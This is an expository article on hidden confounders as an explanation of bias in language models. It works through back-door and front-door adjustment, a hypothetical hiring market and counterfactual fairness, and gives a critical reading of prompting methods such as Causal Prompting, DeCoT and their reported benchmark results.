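# Hidden confounders as an explanation of bias in language models

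## Confounders, interventions and two meanings of bias

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them correlated even if neither affects the other, and it is hidden when nobody has recorded its values. Some researchers attribute bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to a hidden confounder that influences both a model's input and its output. As a result, they argue, a name, a dialect or a misleading hint in the input tends to accompany a certain kind of answer. Others place the hidden variable in the training text, in circumstances that the input leaves out, or inside the network, and some explain bias without one. Most of the terms in this dispute come from causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone acted on a system instead of only observing it.

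### From training text to answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, developers run the function on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, often many billions of numbers, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Any regularity in the text helps predict the next token, including regularities about which people hold which jobs, and the parameters come to reflect it. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples. One common form is instruction tuning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, describe as fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks phrased as natural-language instructions.

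The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use. A user supplies a prompt, and the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer, and every later token depends on those steps as well as on the prompt. Below, X stands for the prompt, R for the written reasoning, Y for the output and U for an unobserved variable. In examples without a language model, X is the supposed cause and Y the outcome.

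### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean a difference in how a model treats social groups. The standard illustration, which Liu and colleagues repeat, is a model that associates firefighters with men and nurses with women. Bias can also mean a systematic error caused by an irrelevant cue, such as an option's position in a list, and this kind need not involve a social group. Liu and colleagues use both meanings within a few pages. Their discussion of fairness concerns stereotypes, while their discussion of reasoning covers work in which a "knowledge bias" from pretraining acts as a confounder and leads to wrong answers.

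A model can score high on one kind of bias and low on the other. *CogBias* (2026) reports tests of three models in which each question appears twice, once with a biasing feature and once without. The models picked the first option in a list 78.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance, and order bias was 50.7%. Stereotype bias in the same models was close to zero. That score somewhat understates their bias, since they often refused to answer the questions about social groups, and refusing doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

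Even the direction of a group difference can depend on how one measures it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) applies the factorial survey experiment, a method from sociology, to language models. In this method, respondents judge descriptions of people whose attributes vary between descriptions. Instruction-tuned models judged marginalised groups more favourably, but less explicit tasks still revealed negative biases against them.

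The word "disparity" can cover both uses of "bias": a systematic difference in a model's outputs between groups, or between cues that should not matter. Whether a cue should matter is a judgement that statistics cannot settle. For example, a name should affect advice on how to pronounce it but not a hiring recommendation. Statisticians also use "bias" to mean the gap between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate, and a hidden confounder is a classic source of that gap. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from switching between this statistical meaning and the other two.

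### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes plus independent noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal version, which has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains;
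- a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, which the data may show to be small, while a missing arrow rules it out.

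Authors differ on whether the background variables may be correlated with one another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that the term "structural causal model" has been used for both versions. The version with independent background variables is easier to read, because any factor that affects two variables must appear in the graph as its own variable, with an arrow to each.

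A third variable can be related to a cause X and an outcome Y in several ways. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so motivation is a confounder (X ← U → Y). A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect (X → M → Y). In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) give the example of a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If judges treat the same act more strictly because of a defendant's race, race affects the criminal record, which in turn affects the score.

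In the graph X → S ← Y, S is a common effect of X and Y. A common effect does not by itself make X and Y correlated, but looking only at cases with a particular value of S does. If we toss two fair coins repeatedly and keep only the tosses with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other, although neither coin affects the other. Selection, meaning any process that determines which cases enter the data, can produce correlations in this way.

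Correlations alone do not reveal which relation holds. A confounder cannot be defined as anything correlated with both X and Y, because a mediator also fits that description. Pearl concludes more generally that statistical methods alone can neither detect confounding nor correct for it. Both tasks first require some assumption about what causes what.

### Intervening and adjusting

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both rise in hot weather. A month with low sales is probably a cool month, so low sales are a reason to expect less crime. Shutting every ice cream shop would also lower sales, but it would not change the crime rate. The notation do(X=x) describes this second case, in which someone sets X to x from outside. In the model, do(X=x) replaces the equation that normally produces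 X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into X.

Keeping the other equations unchanged is a substantial assumption. Wang and colleagues warn that giving a treatment may change a patient's behaviour or how the outcome is measured, and then the equation for Y no longer holds as written.

Where nobody can intervene, it is sometimes possible to calculate what an intervention would do. The obstacle is the back-door path, a non-causal route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← U → Y. Suppose that U is the only confounder and that its values are on record. Setting X from outside changes neither the share of cases with each value of U nor the way Y responds to X and U together. It only cuts the link from U to X. The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

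P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_u P(Y=y | X=x, U=u) P(U=u)

The ordinary observed rate has almost the same form:

P(Y=y | X=x) = Σ_u P(Y=y | X=x, U=u) P(U=u | X=x)

The observed rate and the adjusted rate differ only in how they weight the values of U. The observed rate weights each value by its frequency among the cases that happen to have X=x, while the adjusted rate uses its frequency in the whole population. If someone assigns X at random, the two sets of weights are the same, so a randomised experiment needs no adjustment.

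Other variables can replace U in the formula if they block every back-door path and none of them is an effect of X. The second condition matters because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and adjusting for a common effect can create a correlation.

A causal quantity is identified if the stated assumptions and the distribution of the observed data together determine its value. When U is unobserved and no recorded variable blocks the path through it, the effect of X on Y is generally not identified. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell recall the tobacco industry's argument that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. With data on smoking and cancer alone, nobody can tell how much of the correlation is due to such a gene. An analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the gene's influence would have to be to explain the whole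 correlation. Front-door adjustment can also estimate the effect of smoking despite the unobserved confounder, if the analyst finds a mediator that carries the whole effect and meets the method's other conditions.

### A hiring example

In a hypothetical labour market, half of all applicants had some background advantage, perhaps a well-connected school, that no record mentions. U is 1 for applicants who had the advantage and 0 for those who did not, so P(U=1)=0.5. Every name is either type w or type b, and the probability of a type w name is 0.8 for applicants with the advantage and 0.2 for those without it. Employers ignore names. The probability of being hired is 0.3+0.4U, which is 0.7 with the advantage and 0.3 without it. The graph has arrows from U to the name and from U to the hiring decision, but not from the name to the decision.

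In a population of 1,000 applicants the expected numbers are these:

| Name type | Advantage | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | 400 | 280 |
| w | no | 100 | 30 |
| b | yes | 100 | 70 |
| b | no | 400 | 120 |

Of the 500 applicants with w names, 310 get a job, a rate of 0.62. Of the 500 with b names, 190 do, a rate of 0.38. Anyone who sees only names and outcomes finds a gap of 24 percentage points.

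The adjustment formula closes it. Within each level of advantage the name makes no difference, and half the population is at each level, so

P(hire | do(name=w)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50,

and the sum for b is identical. The observed rates differ because 80% of w applicants have the advantage and only 20% of b applicants do. In the notation of the formulas, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for one type of name and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other, where the adjusted calculation uses 0.5 and 0.5 for both.

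A second labour market shows why the adjustment needs U. This market has no background advantage, and half of all applicants have w names. Employers respond directly to the name, hiring w applicants with probability 0.62 and b applicants with probability 0.38. Names and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both markets, but the effect of the name is zero in the first and 24 percentage points in the second. An analyst could tell the markets apart by recording U or by running an experiment that assigned names at random, but not by collecting more records of names and outcomes alone.

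All of this concerns the labour market itself; what a language model would learn from its records is a separate question.

### Three levels of causal question

The observed gap of 24 points measures an association, while the adjusted gap of zero measures the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues place association and intervention on the first two levels of a hierarchy that they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and summarise as seeing, doing and imagining. The third level concerns how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether an applicant who had a b name and was turned down would have got the job with a w name.

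One of their examples shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which nobody can observe. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills every other patient. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Resistance usually causes a visible symptom, high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. The drug looks beneficial in observational data, where about 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But an intervention would show that it lowers survival, since 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40% would if nobody did. Of the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

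A hidden confounder does not always prevent a causal effect from being identified. Resistance is a hidden confounder in this example, but the effect of the drug is still identified if doctors have recorded the symptom. The only back-door path runs from the drug through the symptom to resistance and then to survival, so adjusting for the symptom blocks it and gives the correct 25% and 40%.

The step from the second level to the third is harder. Wang and colleagues borrow an illustration from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is as good a policy as calling tails, but on that toss tails would have earned you $10,000. A trial of the two policies, however large, would show that their average winnings are equal, but not what tails would have earned you on that toss.

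The hiring market has the same feature. Suppose an experiment assigns names at random and finds a hiring rate of 0.50 for both types. Every applicant might have received the same decision under either name, or a w name might win the job for some applicants and lose it for an equal number of others. The experiment yields the same averages in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an assumption about the mechanism, here that the hiring equation contains no name. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, except in a vanishingly small set of structural causal models, data from one level do not settle the questions of the level above.

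### Counterfactual fairness

A well-known definition of fair treatment belongs to the third level. In 2017 Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the group, W the other recorded attributes, Y the output of the decision rule, and U the background variables of the causal model. The rule is counterfactually fair if, for every individual with W=w and A=a, every output y and every alternative group a′,

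P(Y_{A←a}(U)=y | W=w, A=a) = P(Y_{A←a′}(U)=y | W=w, A=a).

The subscript A←a′ means that the equation for A is replaced by the value a′. To compute either side, one estimates the probable values of U from what is known about the person, changes A, and then recomputes everything that depends on A. The last step distinguishes the definition from simply changing one entry on a form and leaving the others as they were. For example, if group membership affects which school a person attends, the school changes too.

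Kusner and colleagues use U for all the background factors that make up an individual. These need not be confounders, though U is easily misread that way. In their example of loan default, an applicant's group affects the chance of having a job, and the job affects default. The background factors are the applicant's qualifications and the prejudice of the person hiring. Both influence employment but not the applicant's group, so neither confounds group and default. In another of their examples, U is a driver's aggression, which confounds car colour and accidents because aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. It does not confound race and accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars would be unfair by the definition, even if its formula did not include race.

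Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no hidden cause with outcomes. Rho and colleagues are less sure, and draw birthplace as a common cause of race and risk score. Either way, a U in a paper on counterfactual fairness is not evidence that a hidden confounder exists.

Confounding also bears on whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that decisions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. In the hiring market, if the group is the type of name, changing it would not change any individual decision, so hiring is counterfactually fair. But the hiring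 rates are 0.62 and 0.38, so demographic parity fails. Counterfactual fairness can imply demographic parity only where nothing like the background advantage influences both the group and the decision.

Many readers will think it wrong to call that labour market fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that if a decision passes the test only because it relies on a cause of the protected attribute, the list of protected attributes is at fault, since it should normally include such causes. Hiring fails the test once the background advantage is on the list, because an applicant's chance of getting the job would have been 0.7 with the advantage and 0.3 without it. The causal graph might also be wrong. If membership of a social group gave people the advantage, the advantage would be a mediator between group and job, and adjusting for it would hide the route by which the group affects who gets hired.

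## The view that a hidden variable confounds prompt and answer

In the hypothetical hiring market, a background advantage influenced both the applicant's name and the employer's decision. Several research groups draw the same graph for a language model. The prompt X replaces the name, the answer Y replaces the decision, and an unobserved variable U influences both (X ← U → Y). If they are right, part of the association between prompts and answers comes from U rather than from the prompts' effect on the answers, and a calculation that removes that part should make the answers less biased.

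### What the hidden variable stands for

The idea began with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) posited an unobserved confounder of texts and their labels, which creates misleading correlations in the training data. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the graph to a finished model answering a prompt. In that paper, U is a "latent concept", or an implicit result of reasoning, that the model follows instead of the reasoning it writes down. It comes from pretraining and instruction tuning, where certain patterns of text accompany certain answers. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), U consists of the social and linguistic biases that a model inherits from its pretraining data.

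The argument for a hidden variable starts with mistakes that the prompt's content does not explain. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often reasoned correctly for several steps and then drew the wrong conclusion, as if something other than the written steps determined the answer. They also found that accuracy fell when they replaced ordinary test questions with adversarial ones, which disrupt the surface patterns a model might rely on. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA3, a small open model from 2024, scored 76.17% on the original questions and 57.16% on versions with irrelevant sentences added, numbers changed or words swapped for their opposites.

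Nobody can list everything a model learned from billions of documents, let alone measure it for each prompt, so back-door adjustment for U is impossible. Some other causal methods use the scores that a model assigns to possible answers, but many companies do not release those scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted a method that did not require measuring U or access to the model's internals.

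The arrow from U to Y is easy to justify, because the model's parameters retain what it learned in pretraining. The arrow from U to X is harder to justify, because a user writes the prompt. During peer review of *DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer asked why a query would depend on anything in the model. Wu and colleagues replied that models train on prompts and instructions written by people, so some dependence between what users ask and what a model has learned is unavoidable. They also cited eleven earlier papers with a similar arrow. The reviewer raised the paper's score slightly but still objected that intervening on the model's knowledge should not change the query.

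A popular misconception is perhaps the best example of a hidden variable that could affect both prompt and answer. People who hold the misconception repeat it in their prompts, and it is also common in the model's training text. Across many users and topics, the wrong answers that prompts suggest would then tend to be ones the model already leans towards.

### The front-door formula

Suppose half of all topics involve a misconception (U=1) and half do not (U=0). A prompt suggests a certain wrong answer (X=1) with probability 0.8 on topics with a misconception and 0.2 on the others. The model's written reasoning supports that answer (R=1) with probability 0.75 if the prompt suggests it and 0.25 if not. The model's final answer is that wrong answer (Y=1) with probability 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.4U.

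In records of such conversations, 72% of the prompts with the suggestion receive the wrong answer, compared with 28% of those without it. An experiment that inserted or removed the suggestion at random would produce rates of 60% and 40%. The observed gap of 44 percentage points is more than twice the true effect of 20 points.

Front-door adjustment recovers the 60% and 40% without any record of U. It uses the written reasoning R as a mediator, which has to meet three conditions:

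1. R lies on every causal path from X to Y, so the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning.
2. No unblocked back-door path leads from X to R.
3. X blocks every back-door path from R to Y.

All three conditions hold in a graph whose only arrows are X → R → Y, U → X and U → Y. An arrow from U to R would violate the last two, because the hidden variable would then affect the reasoning as well as the answer.

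The derivation splits the effect of X on Y into two links and works out each from observed data. For the link from prompt to reasoning, the only back-door path is X ← U → Y ← R. Y is a common effect of U and R, so it blocks this path. Nothing needs adjusting, and

P(r | do(x)) = P(r | x).

For the link from reasoning to answer, the back-door path is R ← X ← U → Y. The prompt blocks it, and the prompt is on record, so the ordinary back-door formula applies with X as the adjusting variable:

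P(y | do(r)) = Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | r, x′).

The prompt acts on the answer only through the reasoning, so the two links combine by summing over all possible reasoning:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | r, x′).

Here x is the prompt whose effect we want to find, while x′ runs over every prompt in the population, weighted by how common it is. In the example, reasoning that endorses the wrong answer leads to that answer 82% of the time when the prompt contains the suggestion and 58% of the time when it doesn't. The two kinds of prompt are equally common, so P(Y=1 | do(R=1)) is the average of these rates, 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.30 for reasoning that does not endorse the wrong answer. The total is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 with the suggestion in the prompt and 0.40 without it, as in the experiment.

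The correction comes entirely from the inner sum over x′. If an analyst uses only the prompt actually given, the formula becomes Σ_r P(r | x) P(y | r, x), which equals the observed rate P(y | x) by the law of total probability. In the example, this gives 72%, which still includes all the confounding.

### How Causal Prompting works

Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure that needs only a model's written output. Their point of comparison is self-consistency, a standard technique in which a model writes many chains of thought for one question and the most frequent final answer wins. Causal Prompting starts in the same way and then adds a second round:

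1. The model receives the question along with a few demonstrations, which are solved examples, and writes 40 chains of thought.
2. An encoder, a smaller model that converts text into lists of numbers, places similar chains close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the 40 chains into eight groups.
3. The chain nearest the centre of each group represents it, and the group's share of the 40 chains serves as P(r | x).
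4. For each representative chain, the encoder searches the training questions for incorrect chains that resemble it. A new prompt shows the model a few of these, each with a corrected version, and asks it to improve the representative chain.
5. The model answers each of the eight new prompts ten times. An answer's share of the ten serves as P(y | do(r)). Multiplying by the group's share and adding up over the groups gives the final score for each answer.

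The retrieval step approximates the sum over x′. Computing the full sum would require the probability of an answer given this chain of reasoning and every other prompt, but a chain about one arithmetic problem would hardly ever follow a prompt about another. Zhang and colleagues adapt an approximation from earlier work on neural networks that replaces the average output over many inputs with the output for one average input. Prompts can't be averaged, so they choose the demonstrations that seem most useful for improving the chain.

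In one worked example from Causal Prompting, a merchant wants the larger profit and can buy either jewellery for $5,000, which should rise in value by 2.5%, or electronics for $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The right answer is $125. Of the 40 chains, 19 gave $96 and 18 gave $125, so self-consistency selected $96. In the incorrect chain shown in the paper, the model worked out both increases but then picked the purchase with the higher total value. Causal Prompting scored $125 at 0.755 and $96 at 0.1725, so it selected the right answer.

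In the printed numbers, the representatives of six groups answered $125. Those groups held 33 of the 40 chains, although only 18 chains had given that answer, so at least 12 of the 19 chains that answered $96 must have been placed in them. A vote by group size alone would have given $125 a score of 0.825, higher than its score after the second round. The clustering therefore reversed the decision, and the step that stands in for the sum over x′ contributed nothing to the reversal. The clustering probably grouped chains with different answers because their text was almost identical until the last lines.

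### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and GPT-3.5, models released between 2022 and 2024. Later models have long overtaken them, so the scores are of historical interest. Causal Prompting had the highest overall score for every model on all seven datasets. These are the results for LLaMA3, as percentages:

| Test | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|
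| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.41 | 87.95 |
| MATH (competition algebra) | 56.61 | 62.76 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), exact match | 52.70 | 58.50 |
| MuSiQue (longer questions of that kind), exact match | 41.37 | 48.07 |
| Sentiment, original | 80.56 | 79.78 |
| Sentiment, adversarial | 73.53 | 78.69 |
| Sentence inference, original | 76.17 | 76.67 |
| Sentence inference, adversarial | 57.16 | 58.62 |
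| Fact verification, original | 93.40 | 95.40 |
| Fact verification, adversarial | 79.10 | 82.30 |

The sentiment results fit the theory best. In that task, a model judges what a review says about one feature of a product, and the adversarial versions reverse some of the opinions or add contrary ones about other features. A model that stops relying on a shortcut should do better where the shortcut misleads and slightly worse where it helps. Scores rose on the adversarial versions and fell slightly on the originals, as the theory predicts. On the other two tasks with adversarial versions, both scores rose.

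Two choices in the set-up favour the method. A threshold for agreement among the original chains decides which questions go through the second round, and the main results use the threshold that worked best for each model and dataset. For LLaMA3 on the sentiment data, only questions on which fewer than 60% of the chains agreed went through. Accuracy on the language tasks fell sharply when every question went through. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which pair an incorrect chain with a correct one, usually with opposite labels, and so make the model more likely to change correct answers. The method also uses more computation than self-consistency with 40 chains, though it still scored higher when both had the same budget.

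The demonstrations could explain much of the improvement without any hidden confounder. Each one shows the model a mistake like its own and a correction based on the known answer, while self-consistency uses solved examples without corrected mistakes.

The front-door formula weights prompts by how common they are, regardless of the reasoning being considered, so choosing demonstrations at random from the training questions follows the formula more closely than searching for similar mistakes. Using random demonstrations instead lowered LLaMA3's score from 87.95 to 86.13 on GSM8K and from 62.76 to 52.99 on MATH. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that similar examples give a more accurate estimate. A simpler reading is that the model learns more from similar examples, although two random examples are also a very noisy sample of all prompts.

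Removing the weights lowered the score more. When each of the 80 final answers counted equally, the GSM8K score fell to 81.35, below that of self-consistency. The weights measure how often the model reasons in a particular way, which is close to the information self-consistency already uses.

Higher accuracy also does not show that a method has estimated a causal effect, because P(y | do(x)) describes which answers a prompt tends to produce, not which answer is correct. In the misconception example, when the prompt suggests the wrong answer, a perfect front-door calculation gives that answer a probability of 0.60, so a system that picked the answer with the largest causal probability would be wrong for every such prompt.

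### Variants that use external knowledge

Wu and colleagues had published a related method, DeCoT, the year before. It concerns questions that come with supporting documents, where a model may rely on what it learned in pretraining and ignore the documents. Like Causal Prompting, it treats the chain of thought as a mediator, but it also uses the documents as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects the supposed cause, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. A typical example is a lottery for places on a training programme, which changes who enrols but should not otherwise affect who finds work.

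DeCoT replaces names and other entities in the documents with invented alternatives and records how the answers change. In their replies to the reviewers, Wu and colleagues explained that they change the documents while keeping the chain of thought the same. This is an odd use of an instrument, because if an instrument affects the answer only through the chain, changing it while the chain stays fixed should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the model is also drawing on the documents directly. The test is still a useful check on whether a model uses the text supplied to it.

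Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, objected that Causal Prompting leaves no room for such documents. External knowledge E may influence both the query and the reasoning, which opens a back-door path from X to R and violates the front-door conditions. But E is on record, so an analyst can adjust for it. The conditional front-door criterion asks for the same conditions as before, except that E may help to block the back-door paths. It gives

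P(y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | x, e) Σ_x′ P(x′ | e) P(y | r, x′, e).

Zhao and colleagues then simplify the formula by treating the user's query as a constant, since it stays fixed while the model reasons, and dropping the sum over x′. This leaves Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | x, e) P(y | r, x, e), which equals Σ_e P(e) P(y | x, e). The simplified formula adjusts for the external knowledge but no longer corrects for U. The same thing happened in the misconception example, where using only the actual prompt gave 72%. If the query really is a constant, nothing can confound it with the answer.

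The procedure used in practice also differs. The model writes 30 reasoning chains, which the method reduces to five representatives. The model also picks out the five entities in the documents that matter most to the question and creates five altered versions of the text, each with four of those entities replaced. It then reasons from each version. A representative chain scores highly if the new reasoning resembles it but the new answers differ. The method therefore favors reasoning that keeps its structure when the facts change but reaches a conclusion that changes with them. Zhao and colleagues label the share of changed answers P(y | r, x, e), though it measures sensitivity to the documents rather than the probability of any particular answer.

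In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to give the middle name of an actress in the cast of *Hairspray*. Three of five reasoning chains chose the wrong cast member and answered "Jaret", while two identified Kerry Butler and answered "Marie". A majority vote would give "Jaret", but the new method picked "Marie".

Zhao and colleagues compared all three causal methods on four datasets of questions with supporting documents. With LLaMA3, exact-match scores averaged 40.62% for conditional front-door prompting, 37.91% for Causal Prompting, 37.72% for DeCoT and 36.31% for self-consistency. DeCoT's advantage over self-consistency came mostly from HotpotQA, where DeCoT scored 43.30% and self-consistency scored 36.30%. DeCoT scored slightly lower than self-consistency on two of the other three datasets.

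Conditional front-door prompting was also robust to noise. When Zhao and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into the documents of a science quiz, the method's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 79.65 to 79.39. The score for self-consistency fell from 77.57 to 74.32. A method that favors answers that follow the relevant facts should be affected little by irrelevant ones, whether or not there is a confounder.

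### Adaptive prompting and the case for a single U

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) combines the standard and conditional versions. A small classifier sorts each question by the kind of reasoning it needs. Arithmetic questions go to the standard formula, and questions that rely on supplied documents go to the conditional one, where Li and colleagues drop the sum over x′ for the same reason as Zhao and colleagues. To save computation, the model writes short sketches of equations or linked keywords instead of full chains of reasoning. It writes nine sketches per question, and the method groups them into four clusters and collects three answers for each cluster.

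The sketches usually took fewer than three steps, while ordinary chains took more than six on datasets such as HotpotQA. With GPT-3.5, the adaptive method reached 61.31% exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 57.05% for Causal Prompting. On GSM8K it scored 81.50%, below Causal Prompting's 84.18%. With LLaMA 3.1, it scored 79.71% on GSM8K, above Causal Prompting's 69.67%.

These comparisons depend heavily on how each group runs the competing methods. Li and colleagues report 30.77% on GSM8K for self-consistency with LLaMA 3.1, while Zhang and colleagues measured 82.41% with the slightly older LLaMA3. Li and colleagues' figure for Causal Prompting is also about 18 points below the one its inventors obtained. The improvements reported in successive papers therefore cannot be added together.

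Li and colleagues also defend the assumption that a single unobserved confounder affects the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. They argue that this assumption follows earlier work and keeps the analysis manageable. They also argue from evidence that models often begin correctly and fail at the final step, which suggests that one dominant confounder acts on the direct relation between prompt and answer. They add that sampling varied sketches and choosing demonstrations carefully should limit any bias in the reasoning.

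Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same defence, but they concede that U may also point to R, and that separate hidden variables may confound the prompt with the reasoning and the reasoning with the answer. They set those graphs aside as very difficult to handle. Failure at the last step suggests that something besides the written reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether the same thing affects the prompt. In the merchant problem, confusing the largest profit with the largest total value is enough to explain the error.

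Other researchers have applied the approach to narrower fields. *Causality Meets the Table*, for example, uses front-door adjustment for questions about tables, where it attributes bias to words that often occurred together in the pretraining text.

### Social bias in question answering

Most of these tests measure accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how models treat social groups. Yang and colleagues apply the front-door method to social bias. In one of their questions, security staff at a shop were talking to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the model is asked who stole merchandise. The text gives no grounds for an answer. In their illustration, one cluster of chains cites the lack of evidence, while two others use stereotypes to blame the Black receptionist.

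The procedure follows Causal Prompting, with demonstrations designed to counter stereotypes. Where a dataset supplies both a correct and a stereotyped answer, the model writes a chain of reasoning leading to each. The second prompt shows stereotyped chains that resemble the model's own, next to the sound alternatives. Every prompt also includes an instruction never to refuse, though the model can still choose "can't answer" where that is an option.

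In a worked example, a retiree and a high schooler discuss risky behaviour, and the model is asked which of them is a risk-taker. Six of ten chains chose the high schooler, and three correctly chose "can't answer". The chains formed three groups, containing 40%, 50% and 10% of the total. After the second prompt, the model chose "can't answer" every time for the first and last groups, and three times out of five for the middle one, whose representative had chosen the high schooler. The final score for "can't answer" was 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8, and most of the improvement came from the second prompt, unlike in the merchant problem.

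The main test was BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some give too little information to answer and others settle the matter. Its bias score is positive when a model's answers lean towards stereotypes and negative when they lean the other way. For ambiguous questions, the formula multiplies this lean by the error rate, so a model that makes no errors scores zero automatically. The results on age were among the most striking:

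| Method | LLaMA3 accuracy (%) | LLaMA3 bias, ambiguous | GPT-4o-mini accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 66.5 | 0.29 | 65.5 | 0.28 |
| Self-consistency | 63.0 | 0.45 | 50.5 | 0.74 |
| Request for an unbiased answer | 94.5 | 0.00 | 60.0 | 0.37 |
| Front-door prompting | 99.5 | 0.00 | 99.0 | 0.00 |

Self-consistency made the bias worse for both models, which supports the claim that a majority vote can amplify a shared tendency. A single sentence asking for an unbiased answer worked nearly as well as the front-door method with LLaMA3, but it did little for GPT-4o-mini. On questions about sexual orientation, the front-door method did worse than an ordinary chain of thought with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scoring 88.8% compared with 94.4%. Each BBQ category had at most 200 test questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

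As with Causal Prompting, the demonstrations themselves could also explain the results. They show the model how to reject a stereotype in favour of the evidence, and a model could learn this whether or not a hidden variable influences the prompt. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with one that used the same corrected examples without the front-door weighting.

The results on their other test, StereoSet, fit less well with the idea that the method removes stereotypes absorbed in pretraining. StereoSet offers a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and a meaningless one. When a neutral model picks one of the two meaningful options, it should choose the stereotypical one half the time. Yang and colleagues tested four models on two versions of the task, and in all eight combinations the models started below 50% when given the question alone. LLaMA3 chose the stereotype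 30.11% of the time on the version set within a single sentence, and the front-door method raised this to 39.53%. The method also raised the share in the other seven combinations. Most of these changes count as improvements on StereoSet because they bring the models closer to 50%, even though the models chose stereotypes more often.

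## The view that common causes and selection in the training text produce bias

On a simpler account, the hidden variable U affected the training text when people wrote and collected it, which left a correlation in the text. The model learns this correlation during training, and it stays in the model no matter who writes the prompt. This account doesn't need the arrow from U to the user's prompt that is used in the front-door methods.

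### From hiring records to a trained model

In the hypothetical hiring market, a background advantage influenced both names and jobs, while employers ignored names. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 1,000 records, each of which gives only the type of name and the outcome. Of the 500 applicants with w names, 310 got a job and 190 did not, so training looks for the probability q that maximises

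310 log q + 190 log(1 − q).

The maximum is at q = 310/500 = 0.62. The same calculation for b names gives 0.38.

An experimenter can give the model the same application twice and change only the name. The predicted chance of a job then falls from 0.62 to 0.38, so the name has a causal effect of 24 percentage points on the model's output. In the market, the name had no effect on hiring and was correlated with it only through confounding. P(hire | do(name=w)) is 0.50 for the employers and 0.62 for the model, because the model uses the name and the employers did not.

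The gap can close if the prompt states U. These records never mention the advantage, so a model trained on them alone could not know what to do with it. But suppose that a random half of the records do mention it. A model that fits all the records would then predict these chances of a job:

| What the prompt states | w name | b name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Name, and that the applicant had the advantage | 0.70 | 0.70 |
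| Name, and that the applicant lacked it | 0.30 | 0.30 |

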